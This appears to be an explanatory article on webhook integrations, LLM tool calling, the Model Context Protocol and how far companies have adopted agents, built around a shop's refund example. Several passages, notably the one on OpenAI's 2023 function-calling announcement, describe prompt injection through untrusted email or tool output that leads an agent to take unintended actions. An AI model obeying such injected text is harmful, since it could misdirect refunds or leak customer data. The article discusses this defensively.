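# From webhook integrations to AI agents that read email, query databases and call APIs

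## How does a webhook integration work, and what are its known weaknesses?

A webhook is an HTTP request that one system automatically sends to a preset address when an event occurs, such as a payment going through, a customer filling in a form or a programmer uploading new code. HTTP is the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. A developer specifies which event starts the process, what happens next and where the data goes, and the software repeats those steps each time, so this kind of integration is called a fixed pipeline. Many companies now give part of the work to an agent, a system in which a large language model (LLM, a program that produces text from text) chooses the next step. Agents use the same connections and kinds of credential as fixed pipelines, and they have several of the same weaknesses.

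The programmer Jeff Lindsay coined the word "webhook" in 2007 to mean a "hook" for the web, according to the engineer brandur. In *Web hooks to revolutionize the web*, Lindsay, writing as progrium (2007), defined web hooks as "user defined callbacks made with HTTP POST", a type of request that delivers data. He objected to polling, in which a program has to check a website repeatedly for updates and its author has to write and maintain the code that does the checking. He wanted something closer to the Unix pipe, which feeds the output of one command-line program straight into another. The user would enter an address, and the site would push data there. *From Webhooks to the Evented Web* (progrium, 2012) called the idea a loose architectural pattern and not really a new technology.

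### One refund, from event to chat notice

Suppose a shop takes payments through a payment provider, keeps its customers in a database and runs its support team from a chat application. Whenever the provider makes a refund, the shop wants the customer's record updated and the support team notified.

A developer sets up the webhook once. With Stripe, a large payment provider, the developer picks the event types to receive, enters the web address of the shop's receiving program, and copies a signing secret from the settings page. The secret is a long random string that both Stripe and the shop keep.

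When a refund happens, Stripe sends a POST request to the shop's address, with a signature in the header and a body in JSON, a text format that labels each value with a name. LatticeStripe, a programming library for handling these messages, lists the receiver's steps in order: reading the body exactly as it arrived, verifying the signature, processing the event, and returning a success code quickly, because Stripe resends the message if it doesn't receive one. A comment in Stripe's own Ruby library advises developers to parse the body only after verifying it.

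Parsing means picking out the named fields. Stripe's *Set up and deploy a webhook* describes a short message format whose fields include an identifier, the event type and a reference to the object that changed. The message doesn't contain the refund's details, so the shop's code has to fetch the amount and the customer through Stripe's API. An API is a set of requests that one program can use to read from or act on another. The code then makes two more API calls, one to write the refund into the customer's record and the other to post a line in the chat.

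For calls like these, the code presents an access token, a credential that lets software use an account within stated limits called scopes. Ideally, each token follows the rule of least privilege, which gives a component only the permissions its task needs. The chat token would then allow only posting in one channel, and the database token would allow only changes to the refund fields.

Suppose the customer also typed a reason for wanting the money back. The code copies that text into a field of the record and then sends the chat notice, regardless of the text's content.

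### How the receiver tells a real message from a fake

The shop's receiving address is open to the internet, so anyone who learns it can send a POST request to report a refund that never happened. Security engineers use the term "trust boundary" for the point where data passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted one, as it does when this request arrives. The refund pipeline protects this boundary with the signature check.

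The arithmetic is short. According to Hookdeck's *Stripe webhooks*, a vendor's reference page, Stripe computes

signature = HMAC-SHA256(secret, t + "." + body)

where t is the time of sending in seconds and body is the message exactly as sent. HMAC-SHA256 is a function that mixes a secret key with a message and returns a fixed-length number. Changing one character of the message changes the result completely, and nobody without the key can feasibly work the result out. The receiver runs the same function over what arrived, using its own copy of the secret, and compares. If the two values match, the sender held the secret and nobody altered the body or the time on the way. The comparison is unforgiving: Ripple's *Verifying webhooks*, from another payments company, warns that verification fails if some intermediate program so much as re-indents the JSON.

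An attacker can record a genuine message and send it again, and the signature will still verify because the copy is exact, as Svix's *Replay attack* explains (Svix sells webhook infrastructure). In the refund pipeline, a replay could enter one refund twice. To limit replays, the receiver rejects any message whose time t differs from its own clock by more than a set tolerance, which is 300 seconds by default in Stripe's library. The signature must cover t, because otherwise the attacker could put a fresh time on an old message.

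Svix's *Timestamp tolerance* presents the five-minute window as a compromise that most libraries share. A wider window gives an attacker longer to replay a message, while a narrower one makes the receiver reject legitimate messages when the network is slow or a clock is inaccurate. A replay inside the window still passes both checks, so the receiver should also keep a list of message identifiers and ignore any it has already handled. This list also catches legitimate duplicates, which Stripe's retries routinely produce. Hookdeck notes that setting the tolerance to zero in Stripe's libraries turns the timestamp check off, though a developer might expect it to be the strictest setting.

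These checks establish who sent the message and when, but not whether its contents are true or harmless. A genuine message from the provider can contain text that a stranger wrote.

### Leaked secrets and internal addresses

The attack surface of a system is all the points at which an attacker can put something into it or get something out. The refund pipeline has only five: the receiving address, the signing secret, the access tokens, the fields that outsiders can fill in, and the chat channel that receives the notice.

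The secret needs the most care of these because the scheme is symmetric, meaning that the same key creates and checks signatures. If an employee pastes it into a public code repository, anyone who finds it can sign a false refund notice that passes every check described above. The remedy is to replace the secret, which the Standard Webhooks specification tries to make easier. Nordic APIs' *Creating industry standard webhooks with standard webhooks* describes how the specification's headers keep messages verifiable while the two sides change keys.

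Webhooks also expose the sender to attack. The provider lets customers enter a destination address, and a malicious customer can enter one inside the provider's own network, such as an administrative page that outsiders can't reach. The provider's server can reach it and sends the request. This is called server-side request forgery, or SSRF. Checking the address at registration is not enough, because the owner of a domain name can point it somewhere else the next day. The sender has to check which address the name resolves to before every delivery. A receiver runs the same risk if its code fetches an address found in a message. Standard Webhooks' *The Webhook Standard* lists SSRF, spoofing and replay as attacks that every implementation must guard against, and large integrators have adopted its conventions. For example, Zapier's *Verify signatures* tells developers to use any compatible library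 and always verify before acting.

A competent developer can fix these problems in an afternoon using standard methods. Excess permission is harder to fix because doing so partly depends on other companies.

### Joining applications without programming

Lindsay expected web hook users to be developers and power users. Services such as IFTTT ("If This Then That"), Zapier and Microsoft Flow brought the same kind of automation to people who do not program. The user picks a trigger in one application and an action in another, for example "if I post a picture to Instagram, save it to my Dropbox". IFTTT called such a pair a recipe and now calls it an applet. Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues (2018) reported in *Decentralized Action Integrity for Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* that IFTTT had 11 million users, whose 54 million rules ran a billion times a month.

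To act on a user's Dropbox, the platform needs an access token, which it gets through OAuth, a protocol for delegating access. The platform sends the user to Dropbox with a request that names the scope of access it wants. The user logs in and approves, Dropbox returns a short-lived code, and the platform exchanges the code and its own credentials for a token. The user does this once per service rather than once per recipe, which is convenient but means the token has to cover every trigger and action the platform offers for that service, including those the user never uses. The platform also stores all its users' tokens, many of which stay valid for a long time.

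Fernandes and colleagues asked what an attacker could do after breaking into the platform. They began, as security researchers usually do, with a threat model, which is a structured account of what a system must protect, who could harm it, by what route, and what stops them. They assumed that the attacker controls the platform completely and that services such as Facebook remain uncompromised. They excluded eavesdropping and denial of service. Researchers state such exclusions partly so that readers can see which dangers the proposed defence was not meant to handle.

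The same group had already measured the excess permissions in *Decoupled-IFTTT* (Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues, 2017). Of the 297 services that IFTTT could connect in April 2016, the researchers were able to record the permission process for 128. At 122 of those, the user could only accept or refuse all the permissions together. For 24 services, the researchers obtained tokens with the same scopes as IFTTT's own, then called each API function twice, once with the working token and once with a deliberately broken one. If the error message changed, the working token had permission to call that function. They then worked out by hand which of the 941 functions tested could serve any trigger or action on IFTTT.

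Eighteen of the 24 services (75%) gave IFTTT access it did not need, on average to 26 functions each. The sample consisted of all 16 device-related services that the method could measure and eight popular online services, so it was not random. Ten of the device-related services were overprivileged, which by subtraction means that all eight online services were too. The result for online services is more relevant to a company that connects email and file storage.

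The 2018 paper gives examples of this excess access. IFTTT considered deleting Google Drive files too risky to offer as an action, yet the token it held could delete them. Its token for MyFox, a home security system, could stop the cameras recording. In some cases IFTTT had asked for more access than it needed, but often it had no choice because the service offered only broad access (MyFox had no scopes at all). Fernandes and colleagues built an alternative in which the broad token stays on the user's own device and the platform receives only narrow tokens, each limited to a single function with set parameters. The service also requires proof that the trigger occurred. The design added less than 15 milliseconds per rule and reduced throughput by only 2.5%, but adopting it would have required the online services to change their software.

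### How many recipes are dangerous?

A pipeline with narrowly scoped tokens can still send data to the wrong place if its author configured it to. *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite* (Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues, 2017) set out to count the recipes that do this. The study took 19,323 unique recipes that IFTTT users had published and gave each trigger and action a secrecy label and an integrity label. Secrecy labels describe who can observe an event, from the user alone to the general public. Integrity labels describe who can cause it. A recipe violates secrecy if it moves information from a smaller audience to a wider one, and violates integrity if it lets a less trusted party cause something that only a more trusted party should control.

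By this test, 49.9% of the recipes were potentially unsafe. Some labels depended on settings the researchers could not see, such as whether a storage folder was shared. The share falls to 37.0% if we count only the recipes that violate a rule under every possible setting. One recipe copied every email attachment into the user's OneDrive folder, so any stranger who knew the email address could place a malicious file on all the user's synchronised devices.

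But a flagged flow is not necessarily harmful. When Surbatovich and colleagues examined 200 of the flagged recipes by hand, a little more than a third looked innocuous. For *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?*, Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues (2020) collected 732 applets from 28 people and asked them how they used them. Automated analysis flagged about 57% of the rules, in line with the earlier work. After taking the users' answers into account, the researchers found that just over 3% of all rules could lead to a harmful leak, and 8.6% posed a serious risk of letting someone else take control. Most of the integrity violations only wrote to a log or sent the user a notification.

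The later figures are the better guide to harm in the home, but it is less clear how well they apply to a company. The participants were enthusiasts from home-automation forums, 27 of them men, and so many of their rules turned out harmless partly because the cloud documents involved were private to the user. Business documents and chat channels usually have other readers. The refund pipeline posts a fact about one customer in a channel that the whole support team can read. If outside contractors have joined that channel, the pipeline leaks that fact to them even when it is working as designed.

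The person who writes the definition can also do harm deliberately. *If This Then What?* (Bastys, Balliu and Sabelfeld, 2018) showed that malicious applet makers on IFTTT, Zapier and Microsoft Flow could steal users' private photos or location. Such attacks are easier because people who adopt a shared applet do not see all of its inner settings. Users also have trouble seeing when one recipe's action sets off another. Surbatovich and colleagues estimated that a user with 30 recipes would have about one such chain, which more often than not would include an unsafe recipe.

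Yet the researchers found those chains without running a single recipe. They wrote the recipes as rules in Prolog, a logic programming language, and queried where information could travel. They lacked some details about users' settings, so they listed too many flows. Anyone with the full definition of the refund pipeline can trace its flows the same way. Refund details go from the payment provider to the customer record and the chat channel. As long as the code runs as written, the pipeline cannot send them to an outside email address, whatever the customer types as the reason for the refund. A reviewer can confirm this before the first refund arrives.

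## How does an agent decide which system to call?

The developer of the refund pipeline decided in advance which systems it would call and in what order, but an agent's model selects each call as the task proceeds. The agent's developer gives the model descriptions of the functions it may use, called tools, and the model returns the name of the tool to run next. Ordinary software runs the tool and passes the result back to the model. Developers call this process tool calling or function calling.

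The refund agent has four tools. Two are read tools, which bring data in: `read_mail` fetches a message from the support mailbox, and `query_orders` looks up orders in the shop's database. The other two are write tools, which change something or send data out: `issue_refund` returns money through the payment provider, and `send_mail` sends an email.

### How a tool call works

The developer describes each tool in JSON Schema, a notation for specifying which fields a piece of JSON must contain and what type each one has. In the format that OpenAI's *Function calling* documents (OpenAI makes the GPT models), the description of `issue_refund` might look like this:

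```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund an order to the card that paid for it. Look the order up first.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

The model receives this description but not the tool's code. OpenAI's software formats the descriptions in a syntax the company has trained its models on and inserts them into the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions. The model then picks a tool the way it answers a question, by generating text. Its output is a tool call, a structured request that contains the tool's name and arguments.

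The model has only the description to go on, so the wording matters a good deal. OpenAI suggests asking whether an intern could use the function correctly given only what the model gets. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *Building effective agents* that its engineers spent more time on a coding agent's tools than on its main instructions. The model kept making mistakes with relative file paths after the agent had changed directory. The mistakes stopped when the engineers changed the tool to accept only absolute paths.

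The model can't run anything itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a loop that the developer's own program has to drive:

1. The program sends the model the task and the tool descriptions.
2. The model returns either a final answer or one or more tool calls. Each call has an identifier, a tool name and an input, as Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* sets out.
3. The program runs each call and labels the result with the call's identifier.
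4. The program sends a new request containing the original messages, the model's response and the results.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until the model returns a response without a tool call.

The model's context is the text it receives in one request. After a few rounds, the refund agent's context holds the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the customer's email and the order record, one after another. Anthropic's interface even delivers tool results in the same type of message as the user's own words.

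By default, the model decides whether to call a tool and how many to call, but OpenAI's interface lets the developer require a call, force a particular tool, limit the model to a subset of tools or forbid them all. The shop could, for instance, withhold `issue_refund` until `query_orders` has found a matching order. The `strict` setting makes the model's arguments reliably fit the schema, which is otherwise done only on a best-effort basis. A call that fits the schema can still refund the wrong order, because the schema specifies only the form of the arguments.

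Each call to the four refund tools passes through the shop's own code, which can check or refuse it. But Anthropic runs some tools itself, such as web search, and the search has usually finished by the time the developer's program sees a response. OpenAI's *Programmatic tool calling* describes another variant, in which the model writes a short program that calls the tools.

### The refund agent answers one email

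Suppose the shop's mail provider sends a webhook to report a new message, m-208, from Dana, an honest customer whose kettle arrived cracked. The shop's program starts the agent with the four tool descriptions and a short instruction to handle the message, refund damaged goods reported within 30 days of delivery, and reply to the customer. The run could go as follows.

| Round | Tool call returned by the model | Result returned by the software |
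|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_mail(message_id="m-208")` | From dana@example.com: "My kettle from order 4471 arrived cracked. Could I have my money back?" |
| 2 | `query_orders(order_id="4471")` | Customer dana@example.com; kettle; £38.00; delivered 6 days ago; not refunded |
| 3 | `issue_refund(order_id="4471", amount=38.00)` | Accepted; refund number r-91 |
| 4 | `send_mail(to="dana@example.com", body="Sorry about the kettle. We have refunded £38.00 to your card.")` | Sent |
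| 5 | None. The model returns a closing note: "Refunded order 4471 and told the customer." | The loop ends |

The model, not the shop's code, chose to query the database after reading the email and to issue a refund after the query. It also supplied every argument, taking the order number from Dana's email, the amount from the order record and the recipient's address from text already in its context. In the fixed pipeline, the developer had typed each destination into the configuration. The agent's `send_mail` tool would have accepted any address unless the developer had written a check into it.

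After the fifth round, the payment provider reports refund r-91 by webhook, as it does every refund, and the old pipeline updates the customer record and posts the chat notice. The developer therefore doesn't need to give the agent tools for those two jobs.

If Dana had mistyped the order number, `query_orders` would have returned an error. The model might then have searched by her email address or written back to ask for the correct number, and the run would have taken a different number of rounds. Developers commonly limit the number of rounds so that a stuck agent can't run indefinitely.

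Anthropic warns that errors can compound over a long run. If each of the five responses above were right 99% of the time, independently of the others, all five would be right about 95% of the time (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951). For 50 responses, the figure falls to about 60%. This calculation is too pessimistic for mistakes that produce an error message, because the model can read the message and try again, but a mistake such as refunding the wrong customer produces no error message.

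The developer can also give the model less to get right. OpenAI advises against having the model fill in arguments that the program already knows. In its refund example, if the customer has already picked the order from a menu, the code should supply the order number and the tool should not take it as an argument. Dana's order number arrived in free text, so a model has to extract it.

### What OpenAI announced in June 2023

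OpenAI added function calling to its API on 13 June 2023, with versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 that it had trained to detect when a request needed a function and to return matching JSON. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) already included examples for email, databases and APIs. A request to invite Anya for coffee became a call to `send_email`, a question about the month's top ten customers became a call to a company's internal API, and a question about one client's orders became a database query in SQL.

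In *OpenAI*, a note from the same day, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) called the feature an implementation of ReAct, an existing pattern in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. OpenAI's addition was to train models to follow that pattern.

In the same announcement, OpenAI warned that untrusted data in a tool's output could instruct the model to take unintended actions, as a proof-of-concept exploit had shown. Willison pointed out that this was prompt injection, in which a model treats text that it reads as an instruction, against the wishes of the user or operator. OpenAI advised developers to take information only from trusted tools and to have the user confirm any action with real-world impact, such as sending an email or making a purchase.

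The refund agent can't usefully follow the first precaution, because the purpose of `read_mail` is to bring in text from strangers, even if the shop completely trusts its own mailbox software. The second precaution would require a person to approve calls to both write tools, so the shop would have automated the reading and drafting but not the refund.

### Four ways to handle refunds

People use the word "agent" for very different arrangements. In *Building effective agents*, a note on the Anthropic post of the same title, Willison complained that most people assume everyone shares their definition, and he praised the post for stating one and keeping to it. The post, which Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang wrote in 2024, distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, LLMs and tools run "through predefined code paths", while in an agent, the LLM directs its own process and tool use.

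Refunds can illustrate four arrangements, because fixed pipelines involve no LLM at all and agents differ in how they get their tools.

The fixed pipeline starts only after someone has made a refund. It can't handle Dana's email because its code doesn't distinguish a complaint about a kettle from a question about opening hours. To automate refund requests this way, the shop would have to make customers fill in a form with an order number and a reason chosen from a list.

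In an LLM workflow, code passes Dana's email to a model, which returns a category and an order number in a set format. Code then looks up the order, applies the 30-day rule, makes the refund and sends a standard reply. Anthropic calls this kind of sorting step "routing", and gives refund requests as an example. If the model misreads the email, the code takes the wrong branch, but still one that a developer wrote.

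The agent in the trace above has a closed tool list. The developer decides which four tools it can call, and the model chooses the order of the calls and their arguments.

Some agents start with a way to find tools at run time. If Dana's kettle had never arrived, such an agent could connect to the courier's system, find a parcel-tracking tool there, and use it to check her delivery before refunding her. The shop's developer wouldn't need to have known that the tool existed.

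| Arrangement | What sets the order of steps | What sets the available actions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | The developer's code | The developer's code |
| LLM workflow | The developer's code, branching on the model's output | The developer's code |
| Agent with a closed tool list | The model, during the run | The developer's tool list |
| Agent that discovers tools | The model, during the run | The connected servers, and any filter the developer applies |

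A reviewer can trace every route through the first two before they go live. With a closed tool list, the reviewer can list the available actions but must assume the agent may take them in any order, with any arguments the tools accept. With run-time discovery, the list itself can change after the review.

Anthropic recommends the simplest arrangement that works, which is often a single call to a model. It suggests workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. Developers need some trust in the model's decisions, and Anthropic considers agents ideal for "trusted environments". But it also names customer support, including issuing refunds, as one of the two most promising uses for agents. A support mailbox is among the least trusted parts of a company's systems, because anyone with an email account can write to it.

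The LLM workflow looks like the better choice for most of a shop's refund requests, because most customers want their money back for one of a few reasons and code can apply the rules for each. The agent is more useful for the rest, such as a request from a customer who ordered twice by mistake, returned one parcel and wants the other sent to a new address.

### How an agent finds tools that other companies offer

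In 2023, a developer who wanted an agent to use a courier's system had to write the tool descriptions and the connecting code. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, the courier can publish both for any compatible agent to use. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, an article for the Agentic AI Foundation (Granados, 2026).

MCP involves a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that contains the agent, here the shop's support software. It creates a client for each outside system, and each client connects to one server, a program that offers tools. In the examples in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the official server for Sentry, an error-monitoring service, runs on Sentry's platform, while a server that reads local files runs on the user's machine. The shop would run the host and its clients, and the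 courier would run its own server.

The messages follow JSON-RPC, a convention for asking another program to run a named function. The client sends `tools/list`, and the server returns the name, description and input schema of each tool. The host merges the lists from all its servers into one registry and gives it to the model. When the model picks a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments, and the server runs the tool and returns the result.

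If two servers each offer a tool called `search`, the host needs a way to tell them apart, for example by adding a server identifier to the front of the tool's name. A server's own name isn't reliable for this, because two servers may use the same one. The Model Context Protocol specification, in *Tools* (2026), also distinguishes two kinds of error. A malformed request produces a protocol error, which the model can seldom fix. An operation that fails, for example because a date is in the wrong format, produces an ordinary result marked as an error. Clients should pass this second kind to the model so that it can correct the arguments and try again.

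The server's list may change, and the server can notify clients when it does. If the courier later adds a tool for redirecting parcels, the refund agent may be able to call it without anyone at the shop changing any code. The shop's developer can prevent this by having the host pass on only approved tools.

The server's owner supplies the tool descriptions, which go into the model's context. The specification requires clients to treat annotations (labels describing a tool's behaviour) as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It also says a person "should" always be able to deny a tool call. In technical standards, "should" is a strong recommendation, but software can conform without following it.

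According to the Model Context Protocol project's description of MCP's architecture, the full conversation stays with the host, and a server isn't supposed to see into other servers. But the model has results from all of them in one context and writes the arguments for every call, so it could copy Dana's home address from a database result into a call to the courier. Blocking all such copying would break the agent, because the courier needs the address to redirect a parcel.

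Large numbers of tools also cause practical problems, because their descriptions take up room in the context and cost money to process. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn. Claude's directory alone lists more than 950 MCP servers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), and a single server can offer many tools. One solution is tool search, in which the model first searches a catalogue and the software then loads only the matching descriptions. The model's choice of system then depends partly on what the search returned.

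### What changed on 28 July 2026

MCP's maintainers released a new version of the specification on 28 July 2026. Its main change was to make the protocol stateless, so a server can process each request without keeping data from earlier ones.

Under the previous version, from November 2025, a client had to send an `initialize` request before it could call a tool on a remote server. The server could reply with a session ID, which the client then had to include in every later request. This was awkward for a busy service running copies of the server on many machines, because it had to either send all of a client's requests to the same copy or have all the copies share a record of open sessions.

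The new version removes the opening exchange and the session number. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists a new request, `server/discover`, that lets clients check what a server supports before they call anything. Every server must implement it, but clients don't have to use it.

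A tool call to a remote server now looks much like a webhook, since both are a single POST request with a JSON body. They come from different senders, and a developer chooses a webhook's event and address beforehand, while the model produces the tool's name and arguments during the run.

Some tasks still need memory from one call to the next. The release announcement from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project recommends that the server return an explicit identifier, called a handle, which the model passes back in later calls. For example, a shopping cart server would return a basket number, and the model would send it back with each item. The maintainers prefer this to hidden session data because the model can see the handle and use it across several tools. However, the model has to copy the handle correctly, and the specification tells servers that require a login to check on every call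 that the caller is entitled to use it.

The revision also changed how a server asks for more information. Previously, the server could send its own request to the client over an open connection. Now it responds to the tool call with a result marked `input_required`, and the client gets the information and resends the original call with it attached. A payment provider's server could use this to ask someone at the shop to confirm Dana's £38 refund before making it. The Model Context Protocol project's announcement of the May release candidate spelled the marker `inputRequired`, so developers who worked from that candidate need to correct the spelling.

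HTTP requests must now also name the operation and the tool in their headers, so a company's gateway, which screens network traffic, can block a call to `issue_refund` without reading the body. Other changes tightened the authorization rules and let clients store tool lists for a stated time.

None of this affects how the model picks a tool.

### Webhooks that start an agent

A webhook is a good way to start an agent. In the trace above, the mail provider's webhook started the run. Commercial products work the same way. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* describes saved instructions that run when something happens on GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. Claude opens a new session for each proposed code change that matches the user's filters and receives later updates, such as comments, in the same session.

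Webhooks can also carry messages from an agent to an application. In OpenAI's service for running agents, a session can send a webhook to the developer's application when it needs the result of a function. The webhook includes the session's identifier but not the function's arguments, so the application has to fetch those separately. The developer stores a signing secret to verify the message, as with a payment webhook.

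Starting an agent with a webhook brings the old webhook problems, including the duplicate deliveries that the refund pipeline filters out by message identifier. Anthropic's *Trigger a routine through the API* warns that its endpoint doesn't filter out duplicates. Every successful request starts a new session, so one retried webhook can start several. If the refund agent ran on such an endpoint, two sessions could both look up order 4471 before either had refunded it. Dana might then get £76, unless the payment provider refused the second refund. The shop can avoid this by removing duplicates before it starts the agent.

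The endpoint's access token is a good example of least privilege. It can start one routine and do nothing else, so someone who stole it could not use it to read data. But the routine itself may have far wider permissions.

*Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic workflow as one that invokes an LLM agent as part of its execution. The term combines workflows and agents, which Anthropic separates, because developers fix the outer steps while the model chooses the inner ones. Such a workflow runs on an automation platform and inherits the platform's triggers, identities, permissions and credentials. In "direct triggering", an ordinary user's action, such as posting a comment or sending a webhook request, both starts the workflow and supplies the text that the agent processes.

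The signature on the mail provider's webhook proved that the notice about Dana's email, message m-208, was genuine, but it didn't show who wrote the email or why. This was acceptable in the fixed pipeline, because its code only copied the customer's words into a field. In the agent version, the same words enter the model's context, alongside the developer's instructions and the descriptions of `issue_refund` and `send_mail`.

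## How far have companies moved from fixed integrations to agents?

Companies let models read strangers' emails partly because fixed integrations take a lot of work to build and maintain. A developer has to write a connector for each pair of systems, and it can stop working when either side renames a field or changes a date format. Connecting 5 AI models to 20 internal systems this way would take 5 × 20 = 100 pieces of code. If every model and system supported one common standard, it would take only 5 + 20 = 25. @IT's *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*, an article from the Japanese trade press, presents this as the problem MCP addresses and calls the lower figure an idealisation.

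A common standard would save developers the same work on fixed integrations, so it can't fully explain the appeal of agents. Agents can also handle requests that nobody foresaw. The refund pipeline has no branch for a customer who paid partly with a gift voucher and wants to return two items from a set of six. Such cases may be too rare to justify a developer's time, but an agent with suitable tools might handle even the first one.

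### Agents as universal adapters

Marro and Torr (2026), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, take this argument furthest. They expect agents to bring "universal interoperability", in which any two digital services can exchange data even if one service's owner doesn't want them to. In their account, services stay separate partly because developers have to reconcile data models, business rules, error handling and versions, which makes many useful connections not worth the effort. Large platforms also profit when users find it hard to leave, and their terms of service often prohibit automated access.

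An LLM can lower the first barrier by working out which fields in two data formats correspond and writing code to convert one format into the other. If a service has no API, an agent can use its website, clicking buttons and filling in forms as a person would. Marro and Torr cite WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, where agents' success rate rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.24% for humans. They conclude that a platform gains little by keeping its API closed.

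That is an impressive rise, but a 71.6% success rate still means that more than one task in four fails, and a shop would switch off a connector that lost a quarter of its refunds.

Marro and Torr concede several costs:

- An agent can match the wrong fields or leave one out without producing an error. If the refund agent took the price before tax as the amount paid, every customer would get slightly too little, and the shop might notice only when it checked its accounts.
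- A small change to a web page or an API response can still break the connection, in ways that are hard to diagnose.
- Every prompt and parsing rule becomes something to maintain, and a model update can cause failures in several at once.
- Website owners resist. Cloudflare, which protects websites, leads suspected AI crawlers through decoy pages of nonsense.
- Users may escape dependence on a platform only to become dependent on the company that supplies the agent.

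They also discuss security, and the objection that platforms need to control access to recover their running costs. They think engineering and governance can solve all of these problems. The second and third costs weaken the economic case more than they acknowledge, because maintenance was one of the main reasons for giving up fixed connectors.

Part of their argument doesn't require an agent to make decisions at run time either. They point out that once a model has generated the conversion code, software can reuse it. The company then has an ordinary fixed pipeline that cost less to build than before. LLMs may therefore increase the amount of fixed code that companies run.

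### What McKinsey's 40% counts

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey, conducted between 4 May and 8 June 2026. Among respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share stayed at 22% at smaller organisations.

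The survey defined agents as "AI systems based on foundation models that act in the real world" and that can plan and carry out several steps autonomously. Respondents judged for themselves whether their company's software met this definition. An organisation counted as scaling agents even if it was doing so in only one business function, which favours large companies because they have more functions to try them in. The shares for individual functions are much lower. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* lists the highest across all respondents as 12% in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering.

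The rise of 13 percentage points at large organisations is probably real. With 595 respondents in that group, the margin of error on 40% would be about four points if the sample were random, but McKinsey's respondents are not a random sample of companies.

Only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes) to AI, down from 39% a year earlier, according to IT Brief Australia. The question covered every kind of AI, including chatbots, so the result doesn't show whether agents in particular pay for themselves.

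### Why other surveys give 9% or 89%

Figures reported in November 2026 vary widely. PYMNTS, a business research and news company, studied large US companies. SnapLogic, which sells integration software, published *New Research Reveals 54% of Enterprises Have Abandoned Agentic AI Projects* (2026). The Russian business magazine Инк reported on a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, and Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека* covers one by Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), an IT services company.

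| Survey | Respondents | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PYMNTS | Large US companies | Any use of agentic AI | 89% |
| SnapLogic | 1,000 IT decision-makers in the US, UK and Germany | Deploying agents at scale, or "fully prepared" to | 85% |
| McKinsey, in Tinkoff and colleagues | 595 people at organisations above $1 billion in revenue | Scaling agents in at least one function | 40% |
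| Deloitte, in Инк | 501 executives | Using several agents at scale in a coordinated way | About 15% |
| TCS, in Sostav | Over 1,300 executives in 25 countries | Having agents that safely coordinate work across company applications | 9% |

The TCS question comes closest to describing the refund agent, which works across a mailbox, a database and a payment provider. The SnapLogic figure is the least informative because it combines companies that have deployed agents at scale with companies that believe they could.

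Companies are also much less likely to let agents act than to use them. In the PYMNTS study, 78% of companies would limit agents to reading company directories, and only 20% would let them complete tasks, with or without approval. Most of these companies would presumably not give an agent access to `issue_refund`.

### Downloads, installs and calls

Downloads of MCP's software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to build clients and servers, have grown faster than any survey figure. Anthropic put them at more than 400 million a month in July 2026. By late November they had passed 700 million a month, up from about 90 million a year earlier, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads*.

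The 700 million downloads do not correspond to 700 million agents or developers, because automated test systems often reinstall a library before each run. One small project can add hundreds of downloads a month this way.

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) classified 177,436 tools from public MCP servers and used server downloads as a rough measure of the tools' popularity. This measure has a similar problem. Stein warns that downloads record installations, not tool calls, and may mostly show what developers are trying out. They also miss some real use, such as when someone adds a ready-made connector inside Claude's web application.

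The number of MCP servers on offer is also a poor measure of how far companies have moved to agents. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* (2026) listed 78,140 servers in December but had install counts for only 24,806. Ten servers accounted for about 65% of all measured installs.

Tool calls are a better measure of use, but the published counts come from organisations with an interest in MCP's success. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), from the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the protocol, put August's MCP calls from ChatGPT users at 98 times the January level. Without the January number, we can't tell how many calls that is. Miro (2026), which makes an online whiteboard, reported more than 16 million calls to its server between February and September, with engineers and developers making up less than a quarter of the users. According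 to @IT, Pinterest has estimated that about 66,000 tool uses a month save its staff some 7,000 hours, which works out at just over six minutes per use. Dana's refund took four calls, so the number of completed tasks must be well below the number of calls.

Stein found that software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. He also found that downloads shifted from tools that read to tools that change something outside the agent, such as `issue_refund` and `send_mail`, whose share rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. General-purpose tools for controlling a browser or a computer drove much of that rise, so it doesn't mean that most agents now handle payments.

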